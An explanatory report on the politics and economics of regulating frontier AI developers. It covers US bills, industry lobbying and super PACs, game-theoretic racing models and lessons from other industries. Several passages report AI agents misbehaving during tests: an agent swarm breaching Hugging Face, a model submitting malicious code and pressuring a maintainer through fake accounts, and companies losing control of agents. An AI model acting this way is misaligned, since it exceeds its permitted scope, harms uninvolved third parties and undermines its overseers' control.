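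The draft was stricter than those state laws in some ways and weaker in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft counted safety incidents that had not yet harmed anyone. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws cover.

Safety advocates mostly objected to the draft's pre-emption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told reporters that it did not justify pre-emption, according to ArcaMax. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

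Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the bill would have displaced new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI. The bill would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

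OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of separate bipartisan Senate talks. This support was a large change from its opposition to SB 1047, which had also required audits, but it was consistent with OpenAI's long-standing preference for federal rules over state ones.

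The House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act by mid-September. It was one of 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Political spending

Developers and their investors have also tried to influence which lawmakers are elected, mainly through super PACs. These American political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

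The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group says it wants one national framework for AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws.

Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Public First opposes pre-emption without strong federal rules and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections, and The New York Times reported that it planned to spend $65 million on them.

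#### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records, which found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on Bores's race, counting money for and against him.

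Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". One primary with several well-known candidates cannot show whether the money decided the result, but other legislators could see that writing an AI law might hurt their chances of election.

Brockman's funding of the campaign also conflicted with his company's stated position. OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act six months before Leading the Future helped defeat the bill's author. OpenAI does not control how its president spends his own money, but a legislator would have good reason to consider both his spending and the company's statements when judging what the company wants.

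#### The November midterms

Leading the Future was more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) linked the change in tactics to public hostility towards AI in both parties. The Intercept also reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

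The industry's candidates did badly in close races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans AI super PACs had backed also lost. Public First, which was on the other side, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise found that the well-funded groups had struggled to turn money into victories.

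Some of the most widely quoted figures combine AI with cryptocurrency. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries' super PACs spent $250 million in total. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by 4 November. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White adds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the groups won every safe race, which lets them advertise a high overall success rate.

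Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of the Republicans would probably have lost anyway, and their losses are weaker evidence of AI's effect on voters than they look. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), pro-safety groups did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

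On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not commit their employers.

Amodei adopted the phrase in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He said it had drastically accelerated progress since the summer. The second was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

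His plan had three steps. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators immediately, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits with their governments' help, and those governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Developers need government help with the second step partly because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other developers' leaders responded within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the three endorsed a particular bill. ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

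#### Anthropic's leaked bill

A month later, on 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make preventing the release of a dangerous model even harder legally. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive.

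The draft shows the clearest gap between Anthropic's general statements and its legislative work. The company could have been trying to write something a Republican Congress would pass, since a modest law might be better than none. But it had just said the danger was urgent, and a weak federal law can make legislators feel they have already dealt with the problem.

#### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

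Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law with five elements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the details:

- Risk assessments: developers would have to complete one whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
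- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit: a significantly more capable model could not help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.
- Pacing: the government could stop the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

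Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret. His company's experience with the Pentagon is a reason a developer might insist on that.

On pre-emption, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

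Anthropic has started to follow part of this plan voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the offer grossly inadequate. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. The group stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment. A law could require a longer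 wait without putting Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it would bind every developer that competes in the United States.

#### Who backed what

Other developers spoke out on the same day, but they asked for different things. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, compare the statements:

- Altman and Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.
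- Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact under which humans must always control AI.
- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

OpenAI's proposal is closest to Amodei's because both would make further progress depend on proof of safety. Hassabis backed a principle and said he looked forward to working with governments, which commits Google to very little. Brockman's signature is notable because he is one of the main funders of Leading the Future.

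#### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses the companies of regulatory capture, meaning seeking rules that favour them over smaller competitors. In September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. After the November essay he focused on the cost of tests and audits. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that businesses that adapt many small models could not.

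The strength of this objection depends on which developers a law covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, which excludes almost every start-up. A federal law that required a full audit of each small custom model would be much closer to what Sacks describes. Anthropic has partly met his September challenge with its 14-day wait and its training delay, but neither burdens the company as much as the law it proposes would.

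### The three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would pre-empt stronger state laws, although pre-emption had been central to the Great American AI Act six months earlier.

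- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, has not formally joined this one.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent organisations but adds a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

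The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly limits the speed of AI progress. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a developer to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. The Commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

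The newest texts are so recent that developers' views on them must mostly be inferred from their other statements. In September, OpenAI endorsed the version of FRONTIER that displaced some state laws, so its endorsement may not extend to the revision. The MONITOR Act resembles the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. OpenAI's latest call for proof of safety at each threshold suggests it may be returning to the idea.

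The SAFE AI Act contains most of what Amodei asked for, including embedded evaluators, a power to block models and limits on speed. Anthropic might still object to its liability rules. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, while the draft could make a developer pay for a model's unintended actions even if the developer was careful. Anthropic's response to the Act will be a better test of its position than the essay, because the draft turns similar principles into duties that a court could enforce.

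### Positions by company

The table covers laws and bills on which at least one developer has taken a clear position. "Silent" means the company has no known public position of its own, even if a trade group it belongs to has one.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice | 2025 moratorium on state laws | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Neutral, leaning towards support | Supported | Supported after changes | Signed | Opposed | Unclear; circulated its own draft |
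| OpenAI | Opposed | Neutral; wanted federal or EU compliance to count | Supported after changes | Signed | Silent on the ban itself; asked for federal pre-emption | Supported its audits |
| Google | Opposed | Silent | Silent | Signed, with reservations | Supported, according to press reports | Silent |
| Meta | Opposed | Neutral; called it a positive step once signed | Silent | Refused | Supported, according to press reports | Silent |
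| SpaceX (xAI) | Supported by Musk | Silent | Silent | Signed the safety chapter only | Silent | Silent |

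## The arguments for and against strong regulation of frontier developers

By late 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers were asking governments to help slow their industry down. David Sacks replied that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true, but a simple model of competition shows why a company might still want a law that binds its rivals too.

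### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally strong developers each choose to be careful or fast. A careful company tests its models thoroughly and delays a release when the tests go badly. A fast company tests less and releases sooner. The payoffs are long-run profits in made-up units:

- If both are careful, each earns 6.
- If only one is fast, it takes customers from the other. It earns 8 and the careful company earns 2.
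- If both are fast, neither gains an advantage and rushed work costs them money, so each earns 4.

A company earns more by going fast, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, going fast earns 8 instead of 6, and if the rival is fast, it earns 4 instead of 2. Both companies therefore go fast and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. Either company could slow down alone, as Sacks says, but its profit would fall from 4 to 2.

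Now suppose both companies sign a pledge to be careful, and breaking it lowers a company's payoff by 1 through lost reputation. Going fast then yields 7 against a careful rival and 3 against a fast one. Being careful yields only 6 and 2, so both companies still go fast. Without a penalty, going fast always yields exactly 2 more than being careful, so only a penalty above 2 makes care the better choice.

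That cost could be the expected legal penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches one offence in ten, the fine has to exceed 20. A regulator that inspects often can set much smaller fines.

Pledges work better if customers punish accidents. Suppose they do, so that a company that goes fast alone earns 5 instead of 8. A company now earns more by being careful if its rival is careful (6 rather than 5), but still earns more by going fast if its rival does (4 rather than 2). So neither company has a reason to break the pledge if each is more than two-thirds sure that the other will keep it. Below that level, going fast earns more on average. Outside evaluators could provide this confidence even if they had no power to punish.

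The table shows what one company earns in each version. The penalty in the third and fifth rows is 3.

| Version | Rival is careful: careful / fast | Rival is fast: careful / fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 6 / 8 | 2 / 4 | Both go fast |
| Reputational cost of 1 | 6 / 7 | 2 / 3 | Both go fast |
| Expected penalty of 3 | 6 / 5 | 2 / 1 | Both are careful |
| Customers punish accidents | 6 / 5 | 2 / 4 | Both careful or both fast, depending on trust |
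| Penalty applies only at home | 6 / 5 | 2 / 1 | The home company is careful and the foreign one goes fast |

### Whether the market rewards care

The choice between a pledge and a law depends partly on whether the market rewards care. Amodei thinks it can, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his own account, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he still wants a law.

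Customers probably put less pressure on frontier developers to spend on safety than on the businesses that use their models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally makes the sellers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may spend too little, because it is not paid for all the benefit this spending creates. The paper is theoretical and deals with harms such as misinformation and misuse, not catastrophes, where the gap between private and public benefit would be larger.

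### The China objection

The last row of the table illustrates the most common objection to strict national rules, which is that they give the lead to foreign companies they cannot control. A foreign company that no penalty reaches will go fast. The home company then earns 2 if it is careful and 1 if it goes fast and pays the penalty, so it stays careful while its rival earns 8. Without the law, each would have earned 4.

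Supporters of regulation reply that the game assumes equal companies, and that a rival well behind gains less from a delay. This is why Amodei wants to keep American export controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety. Supporters also note that a law can cover foreign companies' sales, as the EU AI Act does. Such a law would not affect a model that China uses only at home or in its armed forces.

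The objection also applies to some rules more than others. A long mandatory delay could make the United States lose its lead, but reporting an incident takes little time. Requiring developers to protect model weights from theft would even help preserve the lead, since a foreign rival could otherwise catch up by stealing them.

### What the game leaves out

The game has only two companies, and each chooses once. Real developers choose repeatedly and can react to each other, and a large enough disaster could ruin them all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a game with these features. In their game, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both companies' profits.

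When the risk is low, the companies always race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they slow down without government intervention. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety research and more patience about profits both make restraint more likely. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This supports requiring companies to disclose what they have built internally, not just what they have released.

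The simplest version of the model assumes a constant risk of disaster. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both companies race, and by 10% when both advance only as fast as safety research. Two equal companies then earn more if both race, unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 10% a year. They compare the extra growth with their own lost profits and ignore everyone else's losses. The public would suffer the disaster too, so it would presumably want them to slow down at a far lower risk.

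*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. If real companies behave the same way, those that are behind may need more supervision than the leader.

The simple game also assumes that a regulator can tell a careful company from a fast one, which favours regulation. But because it counts only the two companies' profits and leaves out everyone else, it understates the case for regulation.

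### Arguments for regulation

Harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, is the standard reason for regulating any dangerous industry. A developer gets the revenue from a new model, but other people may bear much of the damage if the model helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Even a well-run company that maximises profit will then take more risk than the public would choose. Sacks answers that developers are responsible for making their products safe and that fears of harm are "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He is right that developers are best placed to fix their own models, but being best placed does not give them enough reason to do so.

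The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example of an externality, because OpenAI took the risk but another company was attacked. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, and the agents were apparently looking for the answers. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but the agents got into five of its customer datasets, though the damage was small.

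The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem that month. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. This case supports regulation less clearly, because a government body was running the test. Together, the two incidents are good evidence that agents can act against outsiders during testing, before release. They support rules on containing tests, but those rules should also bind government testers.

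Developers also know much more than the public about what their models do. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim, and the two counts may use different definitions. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. That is a reasonable defence against singling out OpenAI, but it strengthens the case for a rule that covers all developers.

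### Arguments against regulation

#### Regulators lack expertise

A government agency has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. The Institute for Security and Technology applied this concern to the pre-release tests that OpenAI proposed in June. Under that plan, a developer could release its model anyway if the government's testers missed a deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the testers had the capacity to finish on time. But the institute also thought a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It counted only about five frontier laboratories, and an agency needs far fewer experts to supervise five companies than a whole industry.

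#### Rules age quickly

In his June essay, Amodei compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in 2026, and Congress could not revise a statute that often. A law that lists particular tests could soon require companies to run tests that have become useless. The usual solution is for the legislature to set the duty and an agency to update the details. That keeps the rules current but gives officials more discretion, which critics of state power dislike. Amodei concludes that governments should act faster rather than stay out.

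#### Large companies capture the rules

Others besides Sacks accuse the leading developers of regulatory capture. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the developers may want to block new competitors, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says Amodei's warnings conveniently crush his competition.

Some people who want stricter regulation share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. Karpf wants the government to write the rules without letting the industry shape them, and to hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

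Regulatory capture is a real risk, but it is a weak argument for self-regulation, which lets the companies write all the rules. It is a better reason to check whom each proposal would burden. Having to publish a safety framework places almost no burden on Anthropic, while having to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one would be a substantial burden.

#### Small and open developers bear the cost

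A $5 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Most proposals address this disparity with size thresholds. According to Quartz, Anthropic's June plan would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on research and development.

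Thresholds like these largely resolve the objection for start-ups, but not for a large developer that publishes its weights, such as Meta. A law that required such a developer to monitor or recall every copy would in effect ban open release of the most capable models. That may be the right result for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but legislators should decide it openly.

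### What the Anthropic case shows about state power

Critics of regulation also fear that a government will use its power over developers for other purposes, such as silencing criticism by threatening a company's licence or demanding changes to how a model answers political questions. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this fear much more concrete, since one of the two courts found that officials had punished the company for public criticism.

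The government acted without any law on AI safety, using procurement laws and later export controls. So declining to regulate AI does not protect developers from the state. It may even leave them more exposed, because officials who want to act have to stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

The case does show the danger of letting officials act on a broad definition of risk before hearing from the company. A safety law could instead name the tests a model has to pass, require written reasons, and give the developer a hearing before the decision or very soon after it. These protections might not work. The 2018 procurement law also had notice rules, and the D.C. Circuit treated any failure to follow them as harmless.

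A licensing power could also do more damage than the Pentagon's power to exclude Anthropic from one large market, because a regulator could stop a company from selling a model to anyone by refusing it a licence.

The government could also abuse its power by being lenient with a supplier that accepts every military use. For both reasons, an independent regulator would be safer than one that answers to the defence secretary or the White House.

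### How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three common problems. Badly run companies may join a scheme to improve their image (adverse selection). Members may make less effort once they have joined if nobody checks on them (moral hazard). Companies that stay out still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding). How much these problems matter depends largely on the penalties for breaking the rules.

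#### Chemicals

The American chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 to improve its poor public image. Members accepted codes on pollution and safety but faced no penalties for breaking them. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox studied 1,500 companies and found that members cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

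From 1988 to 2001, members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But they had fewer accidents, by 0.7 to 3 per 100 plants each year, depending on the method of estimation. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI developers will regulate themselves best where a failure would hurt their own business.

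#### Nuclear power

The strongest example in favour of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant, and a plant's rating affects its insurance. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that the typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none by 2011. Wallace is a former nuclear executive, and his figures have no comparison group. A federal regulator also supervised the plants throughout, so the decline cannot be attributed to the institute alone.

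According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered why the nuclear industry's safety institute had worked. One bad operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation, every operator needed the government's permission to run a plant, and there were only 26 companies. AI has even fewer frontier developers, and an accident at one damages them all. But frontier developers do not need permission to operate, and no insurer is known to base their premiums on what outside assessors find.

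#### Offshore oil

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 killed 11 workers and released more than four million barrels of oil. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) blamed both the companies and the government. It found that the regulators needed more technical expertise and independence from politics, and it recommended that the industry police itself as a supplement to government enforcement. The disaster is therefore evidence against relying on self-regulation alone and against assuming that having a regulator is enough.

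#### Sugar in Britain

Britain tried a compulsory measure and a voluntary one to cut sugar at about the same time, and *Outcomes of sugar reduction policies* (Hashem, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared them. From 2018, drinks companies paid a levy based on the sugar in each product. The government asked companies to cut the sugar in other foods by 20% by 2020. From 2015 to 2020, average sugar content fell by about 45% in the drinks and by 3.5% in the foods.

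The levy explains only part of the difference, because sweeteners can replace sugar more easily in drinks than in chocolate. An earlier British salt programme, also voluntary, set separate targets for 80 categories of food and cut the salt in many foods by 20 to 40%. But the heads of major food retailers said they wanted a law because they needed a "level playing field", or competitors would undercut them. AI companies give the same reason for wanting a law.

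The levy also had the advantage that sugar is easy to measure, so the government could tax drinks by their sugar content and let companies decide how to reduce it. No comparable measure exists for how dangerous a model is. An AI regulator would have to rely more on judgment, so its expertise matters more.

| Industry | Pressure on companies | Result | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | No penalties for breaking the codes | More pollution than comparable plants, but fewer accidents | Estimates vary with the method |
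| Nuclear power | Peer inspection, insurance costs and a federal regulator | Automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year to none | No comparison group; figures from a former executive |
| Offshore oil | A weak regulator | The Deepwater Horizon disaster | A single disaster |
| British soft drinks | Compulsory levy | Average sugar content down about 45% | Sweeteners made the change easier |
| Other British foods | Voluntary target of 20% | Average sugar content down 3.5% | Some foods are hard to change |

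### Liability, disclosure, audits and licences

A government that decides to regulate can combine several tools. They act at different times and need different amounts of expertise.

| Tool | When it acts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Usually after harm | Needs no expert agency | Too late for a catastrophe |
| Compulsory disclosure | During development or after an incident | Cheap, and helps companies trust each other | Does not stop a company that reports honestly and carries on |
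| Audit | During development and use | Checks what companies report | Depends on who pays and who can act on the findings |
| Licensing | Before training or release | Can prevent harm | Most exposed to error, capture and abuse |

#### Liability

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company, make it give up any profits from the alleged practices, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation.

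If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total about $400,000, though it could count the violations differently. That amount is far too small to make a large developer choose care over speed. The orders and the loss of profits would matter much more. If OpenAI did acknowledge the 80 incidents to investigators, as the state says, the investigation has also produced information.

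Four nonprofit groups filed a much broader suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The suit also uses the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), it quotes the executives' own warnings and calls five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. When the groups filed, no court had ruled on the suit and the companies had not responded.

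The executives' warnings make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody foresaw the danger. But the groups are asking one state judge to decide how fast an entire industry can move, and no legislature has provided tests or thresholds for the judge to apply. A court could more easily justify and supervise a narrower order about how companies contain their agents.

Liability generally works best for harms that are limited and easy to trace. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little more reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its assets than one that would cost exactly its assets.

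#### Compulsory disclosure

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office as well as the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. One disclosure is not enough to show that the European law works better, since OpenAI might have reported the attack without it.

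Disclosure is the least burdensome of the four tools and the hardest to abuse. It might be enough in the version of the game where customers punish accidents, because customers would learn about the accidents and companies could see whether their rivals were keeping the pledge. It would change little in the basic game, because each company would learn that the other was going fast and do the same.

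#### Audits

Karpf argues that outside monitors placed inside a company fail unless the government backs them with penalties. Bank examiners have power because the law requires banks to admit them. Without similar legal backing, he expects AI evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He says evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there.

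METR's critical review of Anthropic, published a month later, is some evidence against him, but he is right about enforcement, because METR had no power to require changes. A law could keep the same evaluators and require developers to correct the problems they find. It could also have a regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee collected from the developers.

#### Licensing

Licensing can stop a dangerous model before it does harm, which matters most for catastrophes that no company could pay for afterwards. But it also depends most heavily on the regulator's judgment. A regulator that is too cautious would delay useful medical research and better defences against cyberattacks, and the public might never notice the loss. One that is too lenient would give a dangerous model official approval.

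The objections to licensing are therefore strongest when officials have to approve every model and can refuse for any reason. They are much weaker when officials can block a model only if it comes from one of the largest developers and fails a published test. But someone has to design that test first, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest this will be hard.
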